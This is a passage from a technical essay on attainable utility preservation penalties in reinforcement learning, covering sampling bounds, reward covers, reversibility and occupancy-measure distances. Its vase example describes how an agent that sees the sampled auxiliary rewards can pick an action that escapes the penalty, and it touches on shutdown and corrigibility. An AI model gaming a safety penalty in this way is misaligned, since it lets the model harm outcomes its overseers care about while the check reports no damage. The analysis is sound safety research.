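Such a rare reward can still matter. It would be reasonable to dismiss it if D described what the designers may turn out to want, but a uniform distribution is usually just a convenient choice. Many ordinary goals resemble the reward that loses everything, because they depend on only one or two features.

### When the agent has seen the sample

Both derivations assume that the choice of action does not depend on which rewards are drawn. In AUP it does, because the designers draw the auxiliary rewards first and training then favours actions that change little for those rewards. The bounds as stated therefore do not cover such actions.

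The effect can be large. For example, an agent in a room with 100 vases can save time by knocking over any one of them. For each reward function in D, a separate coin flip for each vase determines whether the function rewards keeping that vase intact. Breaking any one vase therefore lowers the optimal value for half of all the reward functions.

If the designers name a vase in advance, the probability that none of the five sampled rewards depends on it is 1/32, or about 3%. They would then wrongly conclude that breaking it harms at most 45% of rewards, but this error is rarer than the permitted 5%. The agent, however, can compare all 100 vases. On average, about three of them affect none of the five rewards, and the probability that there is at least one such vase is 96%. Breaking such a vase incurs no AUP penalty, so the 45% bound, which should fail at most 5% of the time, now fails almost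 every time.

The same problem makes a machine-learning model's score on its training data a poor guide to its performance on new data. The problem shrinks as the sample grows. With 30 rewards, the probability that all 30 ignore the same vase is about one in ten million. But a real agent may have far more than 100 ways to save time, and some of them may harm much less than half of all rewards.

### Fresh rewards

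The simplest remedy is to freeze the trained policy and test it on newly drawn rewards. The policy cannot depend on these, so the bounds apply again. Turner and colleagues did this with 1,000 new rewards.

The test can cover a whole policy at once. For each fresh reward, the designers record the largest loss that any of the policy's actions causes. If that loss is at most b for all of about 300 fresh rewards, then with 95% confidence, a reward drawn from D has at most a 1% chance of ever losing more than b in one step.

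Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, use the same separation for a closely related problem, in which the reward is fixed and the environment varies. For example, a drone has to reach its target in unknown wind. They learn a policy on one set of sampled environments and assess it on another. This gives a guaranteed level of performance and a bound on the probability that the policy falls short of it in a new environment.

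Users can also ignore the k worst sampled environments, which raises the guaranteed performance but also the stated risk. Designers can do the same with auxiliary rewards. If one of 300 fresh rewards loses far more than the others, they can set it aside and use the second-largest loss as b. The share of rewards that may lose more than b then rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Fresh rewards give a valid test only once. If the designers dislike the result, retrain the agent and test it on the same rewards, the selection problem returns. Each fresh reward also needs its own optimal values. Finding them takes little computation on a small board, but in SafeLife, learning the values for a single auxiliary reward took a million training steps.

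### A bound for every action at once

The other remedy is to make the bound hold for every action that the agent could choose. The probability that at least one of several claims fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. With M state–action pairs, each claim may therefore fail with a probability of at most 0.05/M. The condition M · (1 − ε)^N ≤ 0.05 holds whenever

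N ≥ ln(M/0.05) / ε

For 10,000 pairs and ε = 1%, this gives ln(200,000)/0.01, or about 1,220 draws. A single pair needs about 300. The number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so ten billion pairs need only about 2,600. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use the same argument for optimisation problems that split into many convex ones and find the same logarithmic growth.

The correction makes the guarantee much weaker at the sample sizes used in the AUP experiments. With 10,000 pairs, it raises the 9.5% for 30 rewards to 33% and the 45% for five rewards to 91%.

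The guarantee also applies to each pair separately. Different actions can harm different rewards, so fifty actions that each harm 1% of D could together harm half of it. To cover whole policies, the designers would have to apply the union bound over every possible policy. With 2,000 states and five actions in each, there are 5^2000 deterministic policies, and guaranteeing ε = 1% for all of them takes about 322,000 draws. Testing one finished policy takes only 300 fresh rewards.

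A newer form of the scenario approach avoids both the separate test and the union bound. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) studies methods whose output depends on only k of the N samples. Under certain conditions, the probability that a new sample would change the relevant subset is close to k/N for large N. This is useful when a few extreme samples determine the output. AUP, however, averages over all its auxiliary rewards, so removing any one of them can change the penalty for many actions. There is no obvious reason why k should be much smaller than N, and the bound is trivial when k = N.

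### Errors in learned values

All these calculations assume exact optimal values. If each learned value is only within η of the true one after normalisation, a loss can be wrong by up to 2η, because it is the difference between two values. The designers have to add 2η to both the margin on the mean and the limit b. At η = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the margin on the mean grows from 0.04 to 0.14, and drawing more rewards does not reduce the added 0.10.

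In 2019, Turner and colleagues used the same inequality to prove that the AUP penalty converges to its correct value as Q-learning, their method for learning action values, converges. The proof applies in the limit of infinite training and gives no η for a network trained for a million steps.

The errors can also hide damage, because a network that has learned nothing and returns the same value for every action produces a penalty of zero. This matters for SafeLife, where Turner and colleagues found that more complex auxiliary rewards were harder to learn.

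To certify a small loss, the designers need a lower bound on the optimal value after the action and an upper bound on the optimal value after the no-op. The value of any policy they find is a lower bound, because the best policy does at least as well. An upper bound is harder to get, because they must show that no policy exceeds it.

Schnitzer and colleagues face the same difficulty with environments they can observe only through sample runs. For each environment, they estimate a range for every transition probability, wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen confidence. They then compute the policy's worst performance within those ranges. Their main theorem extends the scenario approach to performance values known only with a certain confidence.

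AUP's case is easier in one respect, because every auxiliary reward concerns the same environment and, once the designers have drawn a reward, they know it exactly. One set of ranges for the transition probabilities can therefore serve all N rewards, and the chance that the ranges are wrong counts only once. If that chance is at most 1%, the overall confidence falls from 95% to 94%. The most and least favourable transition probabilities within the ranges also give the upper and lower limits on optimal value. Computing these limits requires going through all the states, which is feasible for a small gridworld but not for SafeLife.

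## Can a finite set of rewards cover an entire class?

Random draws do not bound the worst-case loss, because they can miss a small group of rewards with large losses. Designers can instead choose the rewards so that every member of the class is close to a tested one. Because similar rewards have similar losses, a finite number of tests then gives a guarantee for infinitely many rewards. However, the number of tests needed grows very fast with the number of features.

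### Similar rewards have similar optimal values

Suppose two reward functions R and R′ differ by at most δ in every state. A short derivation shows that their normalised optimal values also differ by at most δ:

1. A policy's normalised value is a weighted average of the rewards it collects. The reward at step t has the weight (1−γ)γ^t, and these weights add up to 1.
2. Replacing R with R′ changes every reward in that average by at most δ, so the policy's value changes by at most δ.
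3. The best policy for R therefore scores at most δ less under R′, and the best policy for R′ does at least as well as that. So the optimal value falls by at most δ. Swapping R and R′ shows that it also rises by at most δ.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves the version without normalisation, in which the optimal action value changes by at most the largest change in reward divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, changing every reward by 0.01 changes the value by at most 1, out of a possible 100.

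Xu calls this a standard result and is more interested in a contrasting one, that the optimal policy can shift abruptly even when the optimal value hardly changes. In the widget workshop, after the action has used up half the metal, a red widget is best for an owner with weights of 0.51 on red and 0.49 on blue. If the weights are swapped, a blue widget is best, but the optimal value is still 0.51. A guarantee about attainable value therefore covers what the agent could still achieve but doesn't cover what it will do.

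A value loss is the difference between two optimal values. Each can shift by δ, and they can shift in opposite directions, so the loss changes by at most 2δ. Now take a finite set of rewards such that every reward in the class lies within δ of at least one of them. Such a set is called a δ-cover. If an action loses at most ε on every reward in the cover, then it loses at most

ε + 2δ

on every reward in the class. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the class-wide bound is 0.12.

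In general, the factor of 2 cannot be removed. Suppose the no-op leads to one permanent state and the action to another, and the tested reward is 0.5 in both, so the loss is zero. A reward that is 0.55 in the first state and 0.45 in the second is within 0.05 of the tested one, but the loss under it is 0.1, twice that distance.

This argument doesn't depend on chance, so it avoids the selection problem that affects random samples. The agent can train on the rewards in the cover, and the bound still holds for whichever action it picks. But the tests have to limit the largest loss, whereas AUP penalises the average, which can be small even when the loss on one reward is large. Errors in learned values also loosen the bound, as before. If each value is within η of the truth, the bound becomes ε + 2δ + 2η.

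Research on transfer between tasks relies on the same continuity. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an agent that has solved several tasks with linear rewards and then receives a new weight vector. The closer the new weights are to those of a solved task, the less the agent can lose by reusing an old policy. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends such bounds to tasks that also differ in their transition rules, which would matter to designers who test in a simulator that does not quite match the real world.

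### How many tests does a cover need?

For linear rewards, covering the class means covering the ball of weight vectors with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. If every feature vector φ(s) has a length of at most 1, two weight vectors at distance δ give rewards that differ by at most δ in every state. (Longer feature vectors require a finer cover. In the workshop, the state with both widgets has a feature vector of length 1.41.)

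Rinaldo and Choe (2016), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, bound the size of the cover by comparing volumes. In k dimensions, a ball of radius δ has δ^k times the volume of the unit ball, so covering the unit ball takes at least (1/δ)^k such balls. For the upper bound, they add weight vectors from the unit ball, each more than δ away from all earlier ones, until no more fit. These vectors form a cover, because any vector more than δ from all of them could still be added. Balls of radius δ/2 around the chosen vectors do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + δ/2, so there are at most (1 + 2/δ)^k of them.

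For five features and δ = 0.05, this gives between 20⁵ (3.2 million) and 41⁵ (about 116 million) weight vectors. Testing them all gives the designers a bound 0.1 above the largest tested loss.

The designers can save some of this work by covering only the surface of the ball. Doubling all the weights doubles the loss, so the largest loss occurs at weight vectors of length 1. The same kind of comparison then puts the number of tests between about 850,000 and 26 million.

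Millions of tests would require a lot of computation in a world like SafeLife, where each auxiliary value function took a million training steps. Turner and colleagues' full runs of five million steps took six to eight GPU-hours each. At that speed, 3.2 million value functions would take roughly four to five million GPU-hours. A large computing cluster could do this, but each further feature multiplies the minimum number of value functions by 20.

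The Lipschitz class is far larger, because a reward in it can rise and fall many times as the features change. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and every combination of feature values occurs in some state. Ten evenly spaced values per feature give 10^k grid points at least 1/9 apart. Around each point, a reward with L = 1 can either peak 1/18 above its usual level or dip 1/18 below it, so the class includes 2^(10^k) rewards with different patterns of peaks and dips. Any two of these patterns differ by 1/9 at some grid point. This is more than 2δ = 0.1, so no tested reward can be within 0.05 of both, and each pattern requires its own tested reward.

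| Features | Tests for linear rewards, δ = 0.05 | Tests for Lipschitz rewards with L = 1, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 41 | at least 1,024 |
| 2 | 400 to 1,681 | at least 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 3.2 million to 116 million | at least a number with 30,103 digits |
| 10 | 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | at least a number with 3 billion digits |

So for Lipschitz rewards, the logarithm of the number of tests grows like (1/δ)^k. Rinaldo and Choe give an upper bound of order (L/δ)^k on this logarithm for rewards that are also bounded in size. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) proves a general lower bound for L = 1. The base-2 logarithm is at least the number of balls of radius 6δ needed to cover the feature space, which also grows like (1/δ)^k.

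For state rewards between 0 and 1, the size of the cover grows exponentially with the number of states. Rounding each state's reward to the nearest of 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 gives a cover with δ = 0.05, and a comparison of volumes shows that no smaller cover exists. This cover requires 10^n tests for n states, so even a board with 30 states would need 10³⁰ tests.

These requirements come from one method of proof, a cover, which uses only the fact that losses change gradually. Knowing more about what the agent can reach may greatly reduce the number of tests, though not every way of reducing it works.

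### Why is one reward per feature not enough?

Testing each feature on its own is not enough to cover every linear reward, even though a linear reward is a weighted sum of features. With five features, it would take five tests instead of millions, but it can miss losses that appear only when features are combined. In the workshop, the loss is zero for "red" and for "blue" but one half for their average.

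The gap widens with more features. Suppose there are ten kinds of widget, and the agent can make one of each after the no-op but has metal for only one widget after the action. Each of the ten single-feature rewards can still reach 1, so all ten tests show zero loss, but the average of the ten features falls from 1 to 0.1. Adding tests for pairs of features would catch this action, but not one that leaves enough metal for two widgets. All 45 pairs would then pass as well, and the average would still fall by 0.8.

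This is because optimal value is convex in the reward. Turner writes it as a maximum of linear functions, one for each way a policy can distribute its discounted visits over the states. Such a maximum is convex, so the optimal value of a mixture of two rewards is no higher than the same mixture of their optimal values. Knowing the optimal values of "red" and "blue" therefore gives an upper bound on the optimal value of a mixture, but designers need a lower bound on the value after an action to show that the action preserves options.

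*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes a method by Nemecek and Parr that finds the lowest ceiling a set of tests can provide. The method writes the new weight vector as a sum of tested ones with multipliers αᵢ ≥ 0, adds up the tested optimal values with the same multipliers, and picks the sum with the lowest total. In the workshop, the only way to write (1, 1) is as (1, 0) plus (0, 1), so the ceiling for "red plus blue", without the halving, is 1 + 1 = 2 both after the no-op and after the action. The true values are 2 after the no-op and 1 after the action, but the two tests give the same values in both situations. For "red minus blue" they give no ceiling, because no sum with non-negative multipliers produces (1, −1).

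The tests become more informative if the designers keep the policies they found, not just the values. The method in the 2016 successor-features paper stores the discounted features that each policy collects. Multiplying these by a new weight vector gives the policy's value under the new reward, without further learning. In the workshop, the policy that makes a red widget after the action collects (1, 0), which is worth 1 under "red plus blue" and provides the missing floor on the value after the action. Since the ceiling for the no-op is 2, the loss is at most 1, or ½ after halving, and in this case the bound equals the actual loss.

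One reward per feature is enough if, after the action, a single policy scores within εᵢ of the best score after the no-op on every feature i. For any non-negative weights wᵢ, the loss is then at most the sum of wᵢ · εᵢ. This follows because, by convexity, the optimal value after the no-op is at most the weighted sum of the best scores on each feature, and the single policy falls short of that weighted sum by at most the sum of wᵢ · εᵢ. The workshop agent has no such policy after the action, since it can no longer have both widgets at once.

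*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which uses an AUP-style penalty in a proof about agents that accept shutdown, avoids the problem with sums but can miss lost options. For each of k chosen utilities, its single-step penalty compares the expected utility of the agent's situation before and after a move, rather than the optimal value. Expected utility is linear, with no maximum over policies, so if the penalty is zero for each of the k utilities, the expected value of every weighted sum of them is also unchanged. But the penalty registers lost options only if one of the utilities describes them directly, as in one of the paper's examples, a utility that equals 1 if the off-switch works. In the workshop, using up half the metal doesn't immediately change the number of red or blue widgets, so a penalty based on those two counts would be zero. A utility that counted the remaining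 metal would register the damage.

### When can a single reward be enough?

Covering the class of all bounded rewards on states with a finite set of rewards was infeasible even on a small board. But one well-chosen reward can bound the loss for the whole class if the agent can undo the action.

Let u be the state after the no-op and v the state after the action. Suppose the agent can get from v to u in T steps, where T may be random. Let ρ be the highest expected discount γ^T under any policy, counting γ^T as zero if the agent never reaches u. The argument for a guaranteed return in k steps still holds with ρ in place of γ^k. The normalised optimal value at v is at least ρ times the value at u, which is at most 1. So for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the action lowers the normalised optimal value by at most 1−ρ relative to the no-op.

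The single reward to test is the one that pays 1 in state u and 0 everywhere else. Starting from v, the agent earns nothing under this reward until it first reaches u, and from then on it can earn whatever it could have earned starting there. The reward's optimal value from v is thus exactly ρ times its optimal value from u, and dividing one by the other gives ρ. If the agent can also stay in u, the normalised optimal value from u is 1, and this reward itself loses exactly 1−ρ. No bounded reward loses more, so in that case one test gives the worst-case loss for the entire class. (For other classes the exact worst case requires a different formula.)

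An uncertain return need not weaken the bound much. If each attempt to return takes one step and succeeds half the time, then ρ = 0.5γ/(1 − 0.5γ), or about 0.98 at γ = 0.99. The bound is then 0.02, as it is when the return is guaranteed in two steps. A risk of never returning weakens the bound more. With a 95% chance of returning in two steps and a 5% chance of never returning, ρ is about 0.93 and the bound rises to 0.07.

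The version of the bound for an agent that is certain to be able to return is Proposition 1 in the appendix of the SafeLife paper. Turner and colleagues state it for raw values, as (1−γ^k)/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 the limit for ten steps is 9.6 out of a possible 100, or 0.096 after normalisation. They assume that the agent can travel between the two states in either direction, and k is the number of steps in the longer journey. They need both journeys because they bound gains as well as losses, both of which the AUP penalty counts. A bound on losses alone depends only on the journey back.

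They conclude that AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. An agent can push a crate aside and put it back later at little cost. How little depends on the discount factor:

| Steps to return | γ = 0.97 (SafeLife) | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.996 (2019 gridworlds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The bound becomes weak when repairs are slow, as the last row shows. At γ = 0.97, it is almost the same for an action that takes 100 steps to undo as for a permanent one.

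A return bound can also stop small losses from adding up. If the world stays as it is when the agent does nothing, u can be the starting state throughout. If the agent can always get back there within ten steps, its total loss relative to the start is at most 0.096 at γ = 0.99, no matter how many actions it has taken. But the starting state is a poor baseline in a world that changes by itself. The designers then have to use the state the no-op would have led to. That state differs from step to step, and each such state needs its own reward and value function. Turner and colleagues point out that the work of estimating reachability between all pairs of states grows with the square of the number of states. With 2,000 states there are four million pairs, and SafeLife has billions of states.

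Exact return is also a strict condition. If the state includes a clock, the agent can never go back to u, so ρ is zero for every action that does not lead directly to u. In a deterministic world, the agent only needs to be able to reach, k steps after the action, any state it could have reached k steps after the no-op. It then misses at most the rewards of the first k steps. Their weights add up to 1−γ^k, which gives the same bound as before.

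Neither condition helps if the action has permanently broken something, and Turner and colleagues note that returning to the initial state is often impossible. For such actions, any useful guarantee requires a narrower reward class.

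## How large is the worst-case loss over a class?

The worst-case loss over a class of rewards has an exact formula for every action, reversible or not. A cover gives only an upper bound on this loss, and the return bound does not account for permanent damage. The exact formula expresses the loss as a distance between two sets, one describing the behaviour available to the agent after the no-op and the other the behaviour available after the action. Its derivation uses only standard facts about convex sets.

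### The attainable set

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state. For a state s′, it is

d(s′) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γ^t · P(the agent is in s′ at step t)

The weights (1−γ)γ^t add up to 1, so an occupancy measure is a probability distribution over states. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses discounted state visits to represent an agent's options, but leaves out the factor 1−γ, so the visits add up to 1/(1−γ). In one of its examples, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay or move to state B, which sends it straight back. At γ = 0.5, staying gives the occupancy measure (1, 0), and alternating gives (2/3, 1/3).

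A policy's normalised value is the average of the rewards, weighted by the occupancy measure:

R·d = Σ R(s) · d(s), summed over all states

The agent can also choose between two policies by flipping a coin at the start. Its occupancy measure is then the average of the two policies' occupancy measures, here (5/6, 1/6), and a biased coin gives any other point on the line segment between the two. The set of available occupancy measures is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

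It also has flat faces and finitely many corners, which makes it a convex polytope. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe it with linear conditions. Let d(s, b) be the share of discounted time in which the agent is in state s and takes action b, and let μ be the probability distribution of the starting state. No d(s, b) may be negative, and every state s′ must satisfy

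Σ d(s′, b) = (1 − γ) · μ(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, b) · d(s, b)

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over states and actions. The left side is the total time in s′. The right side adds the time due to starting there and the time due to arriving from a previous state. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, show that every solution comes from some policy. In state s, that policy takes action b with probability d(s, b) divided by the total time in s.

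In the earlier example with 2,000 states and five actions, 2,000 equations and 10,000 inequalities describe all the state-action visits that the 5^2000 deterministic policies and their mixtures can produce. Summing these visits over actions gives a polytope of state visits, which is enough when rewards depend only on the state.

This polytope is the attainable set. Let K_∅ be the attainable set after the no-op and K_a the one after the action. If the outcome of the action is uncertain, μ is the distribution of the state it leads to. (The same approach would not work with values in place of visits, because value functions do not form convex polytopes, as *Proto Successor Measure* (2024) notes.)

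### From rewards to distances

The normalised optimal value of R after the action is the largest R·q for any point q in K_a. Convex geometry calls this maximum the support function of K_a. If we picture R as an arrow, it measures how far the set extends in the direction of the arrow. The value loss is the difference between two such maxima, so the worst-case loss over a reward class is

max over R of [ max over p of R·p − max over q of R·q ]

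with p in K_∅ and q in K_a. Four steps turn this into a distance:

1. Subtracting the largest R·q is the same as choosing the q that makes R·p − R·q smallest. The bracket therefore equals the maximum over p of the minimum over q of R·(p − q).
2. The order of two maxima does not matter, so we can choose p first and R second.
3. For a fixed p, the expression R·(p − q) is linear in R and linear in q. If the reward class is convex, closed and bounded, as K_a is, von Neumann's minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum over R with the minimum over q.
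4. The innermost quantity is now D(p, q), the maximum of R·(p − q) over all R in the class. It is the most that any reward in the class can lose when the agent has to replace p with q.

The result is

worst-case loss = max over p in K_∅ of [ min over q in K_a of D(p, q) ]

For each thing the agent could have done after the no-op, we measure the distance to the closest substitute after the action. The worst-case loss is the largest of these distances.

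Before the swap in step 3, an adversary names the reward and the agent then picks the best policy for that reward. After the swap, the agent has to commit to a policy before it knows the reward. The theorem shows that committing first does not increase the worst-case loss, provided the agent may randomise. So if the worst-case loss is 0.1, every policy available after the no-op has a single substitute that falls short of it by at most 0.1 under every reward in the class.

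The swap requires the class to be convex. Suppose the class in the widget workshop contained only "red" and "blue". An action that uses up half the metal causes no loss under either reward. But the best single substitute for having both widgets is a coin flip between red and blue, which falls short by ½ under each reward, so the swap would give ½ when the correct answer is zero. If the class also includes the mixtures of "red" and "blue", the correct answer becomes ½, because the action causes a loss of ½ under the average of the two rewards.

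The bounded and linear classes are convex, closed and bounded. The Lipschitz class is unbounded, since adding any constant to a reward function keeps it in the class. Constants do not affect the loss, so we can shift each reward function by a constant to make it zero at one chosen state, and the theorem then applies.

### Gains as well as losses

AUP penalises absolute changes, so it also matters how far the action extends the agent's options. The largest gain of any reward in the class is the same distance with the sets exchanged, which is the largest distance from any q in K_a to its closest p in K_∅. The larger of this gain and the largest loss is the Hausdorff distance between the sets, which is zero only if the sets are equal.

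*Computational Aspects of the Hausdorff Distance in Unbounded Dimension* (König, 2014) gives a different proof that, for any norm, the Hausdorff distance between two convex sets is the largest gap between their support functions over directions in a unit ball. That ball corresponds to the reward class here.

The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose the no-op leads to permanent shutdown, while the action keeps the agent running and lets it switch itself off one step later. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the worst-case loss is only 0.01, because the agent can still spend 99% of its discounted time switched off. But it can now also stay on forever and spend no time switched off, so the largest gain and the Hausdorff distance are both 1. This case led Turner and colleagues to penalise gains. If the action only removes options, K_a lies inside K_∅ and the two versions are equal.

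### The distance for each class

The formula depends on the reward class only through D(p, q). This distance is an integral probability metric, which is statisticians' term for the largest difference in expected value over a class of functions.

**Bounded rewards.** The reward that separates p from q most strongly pays 1 in every state where p spends more time than q, and 0 elsewhere. D(p, q) is then the sum of these surpluses, which equals half the sum of |p(s) − q(s)| over all states. This is the total variation distance. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no state. (Conventions vary: *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) allows functions between −1 and 1, which doubles the distance.)

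The formula reproduces the earlier bound for reversible actions. An agent that can return in k steps can copy any policy with a delay of k steps. The delay changes at most a share 1 − γ^k of its discounted time, so the total variation distance is at most 1 − γ^k.

**Linear rewards.** For R(s) = w·φ(s), the value of an occupancy measure depends only on its average features, the sum of p(s)·φ(s) over all states. We can therefore draw the attainable sets in a space with one dimension per feature. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) computes sets of this kind, again without the factor 1−γ. On a board of nine squares with two features, the set for one square has five corners, each corresponding to a policy that is optimal for a different reward.

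By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest dot product of w with the difference in feature averages, over all weights w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, is the length of that difference. So D(p, q) is the Euclidean distance between the two feature averages, and the worst reward has weights pointing from q's average to p's.

In the workshop, K_∅ is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and K_a is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The corner (1, 1) is the point of the triangle furthest from the segment. The closest point on the segment is the midpoint (½, ½), which the agent produces by making a red widget or a blue one with equal probability. The difference between the two points is (½, ½), which has length 1/√2, or about 0.707. The worst reward lies in this direction, with weights (1, 1)/√2, which agrees with the earlier calculation for weights on the circle.

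If the designers limit the weights with a different norm, the distance changes to what mathematicians call the dual norm:

- If the absolute weights may add up to at most 1, the distance is the largest difference in any single feature. The worst-case loss in the workshop falls to ½.
- If each weight may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The worst-case loss rises to 1.

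**Lipschitz rewards.** Here D(p, q) is L times the Wasserstein-1 distance between p and q. Suppose we turn p into q by moving probability between states, and we multiply each amount moved by the feature distance between its old and new states. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest possible sum of these products. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, it equals the largest difference in expected value between p and q over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. Allowing a constant of L multiplies this difference by L.

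In *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for convex sets of probability distributions, which they use to represent uncertainty about the correct distribution. The Hausdorff distance between two such sets, based on Wasserstein-1, equals the largest gap between their support functions over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Attainable sets are convex sets of distributions, so the result applies to them. It also covers the bounded class, which is the special case where any two different states are at distance 1.

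| Reward class | Distance D(p, q) | Worst-case loss in the workshop | A reward that loses this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded between 0 and 1 | Total variation | 1 | 1 for both widgets, otherwise 0 |
| Linear, ‖w‖ ≤ 1 | Distance between feature averages | 0.707 | Weights (1, 1)/√2 |
| Lipschitz, L = 1 | Wasserstein-1 | 1 | 1 for both widgets, otherwise 0 |

The first and last rows use the reward of an owner who can sell widgets only in pairs. This reward is not linear, and all of it is lost. The Wasserstein-1 distance is larger than the linear distance because it depends on which states the agent visits, not just on their average. A coin flip between red and blue has the average (½, ½), which is 0.707 from (1, 1), but the agent always ends up in a state that is 1 from (1, 1).

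The worst-case losses for bounded and Lipschitz rewards are equal in this small example, but they can differ greatly. Suppose an action leaves a permanent speck of dust that shifts the features of every state by 0.001 and has no other effect. The agent can still follow any policy it could have followed without the dust, but it visits the dusty version of each state. Shifting the features by 0.001 changes a Lipschitz reward with L = 1 by at most 0.001, so the worst-case loss over these rewards is at most 0.001. For bounded rewards it is 1, because the clean and dusty states do not overlap and some reward function in the class gives reward only in clean states.

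### One auxiliary reward, one direction

Testing an auxiliary reward compares how far the two attainable sets extend in a single direction. The triangle and the segment both reach 1 in the directions "red" and "blue". They differ only in directions with positive weights on both features, where the corner (1, 1) extends further than the segment.

Adding the negatives of "red" and "blue" would not help, since the red and blue averages range from 0 to 1 in both sets. These four rewards are the corners of the class in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1. The loss is 0 for all four, but ½ for the reward halfway between "red" and "blue". More generally, König points out that the gap between two support functions is not a convex function of the direction, so its maximum need not lie at a corner of the class.

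In normalised units, the average change that AUP penalises is an average of such gaps, so it cannot exceed the Hausdorff distance for any class that contains the auxiliary rewards. If the average change is large, the attainable value of some reward in the class must change at least as much.

With two features, the mean loss over random rewards depends on how much perimeter the action removes, while the worst-case loss depends on how far the removed part stuck out. Cauchy's formula gives the average extent of a convex shape over all directions as its perimeter divided by 2π. The triangle has a perimeter of 2 + √2, and the segment, counted once for each side, has a perimeter of 2√2. Dividing the difference by 2π gives 0.093, the mean loss calculated earlier for weights drawn uniformly from the circle.

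Cutting off a flat corner barely shortens the perimeter. If the lost corner was 0.1 above the middle of a segment of length 2, the mean loss is about 0.0016 and the worst-case loss is 0.1, which is 63 times as much.

Small differences on the tested functions can accompany a much larger difference on an untested one. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (Škulj, 2016) gives an example with two sets of probability distributions over three states. On two test functions, (0, 1, 0) and (0.1, 1, 0), the bounds that define the sets differ by at most 0.001. On the function (1, 0.5, 0), the maximum expected value is 0.20 for one set and 0.21 for the other, a gap ten times as large. The two test functions point in nearly the same direction, so bounds on them only loosely constrain the probability of the first state.

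Brantley and colleagues met a similar problem in practice. An exact description of their sets can grow faster than exponentially with the planning horizon, so they fixed a list of directions and kept only the furthest point in each. They tested this on small tasks, including an 18-by-18 grid and a car that must build up speed to climb a hill. To check a set, they planned one more step and measured how much the set's extent changed. In new random directions, this error levelled off above zero however long the computation ran. Storing more points reduced it, but it was larger in the task with more features.

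## Can the worst-case loss be computed or bounded?

The distance formula expresses the worst-case loss in terms of two polytopes, the attainable set K_∅ after the no-op and the attainable set K_a after the action. If the designers know every state, action and transition probability of a finite world, they can find the optimal value of any single reward by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Computers do this quickly even with thousands of variables. Finding the worst reward in a class is much harder. Exact methods work for small worlds, and for larger ones the designers can compute upper bounds that hold for the whole class.

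### Why is the worst case harder than a single reward?

For a given behaviour p in K_∅, finding the closest substitute in K_a is easy. With bounded or Lipschitz rewards, the problem is a linear program. With linear rewards, it is to minimise a length subject to linear constraints, which standard software also does quickly.

The hard part is choosing the p in K_∅ that is farthest from K_a. The distance from p to K_a is a convex function of p, which means the distance at the midpoint between two points is at most the average of the distances at those points. The largest distance therefore occurs at a corner of K_∅. Every corner comes from a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. With |A| actions and |S| states, there can be |A|^|S| such policies, or about 10²¹ for five actions and 30 states.

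König shows that the difficulty of computing the Hausdorff distance between two polytopes depends on how they are described. If both are given as lists of corners, a computer can find the distance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the lists. If at least one is described by inequalities, the problem is in general NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient general method. Attainable sets are described by inequalities, but König's proof uses specially constructed polytopes that need not be the attainable sets of any world.

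A closer result concerns regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for a given reward. Huan Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether the regret of one fixed policy can reach 1 for some reward in a class described by linear inequalities. In his construction, the agent faces n pairs of actions. The two rewards in each pair lie between −1 and 0 and sum to −1, so a policy can collect 0 everywhere only if one reward in every pair is 0 and the other is −1. The fixed policy always gets −1, so its regret can reach 1 only if the inequalities have a solution made up of zeros and ones, and deciding whether they do is a known NP-hard problem.

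The proof also works for value loss. If the no-op leads to the n pairs of actions and the action leads to a state where the agent can only get −1, the value loss equals the regret in Xu's construction up to a constant factor. However, Xu's class uses arbitrary inequalities to relate the rewards of different states, and the class of all bounded rewards has no such inequalities.

Neither result covers value loss over all bounded rewards. A short derivation from the maximum cut problem does. That problem asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups, and it is NP-hard. For a network with n points and m links, consider this world:

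1. After the no-op, the agent lands on a random point and chooses group A or group B. A deterministic policy is therefore a division of the points into two groups.
2. The agent then moves to a permanent final state. Each link has two of these, "left" and "right", and a total probability of 1/m. If the link does not touch the agent's point, the two are equally likely. If the point is the link's first end, choosing A puts all of the link's probability on "left", and choosing B puts it on "right". At the second end it is the other way round.
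3. If both ends of a link are in the same group, the two shifts cancel. If they are in different groups, the shifts add up, and one of the link's final states becomes more likely by 1/(nm).
4. After the action being assessed, the agent has no choices. It waits for one step and then moves to a final state, with all 2m equally likely.

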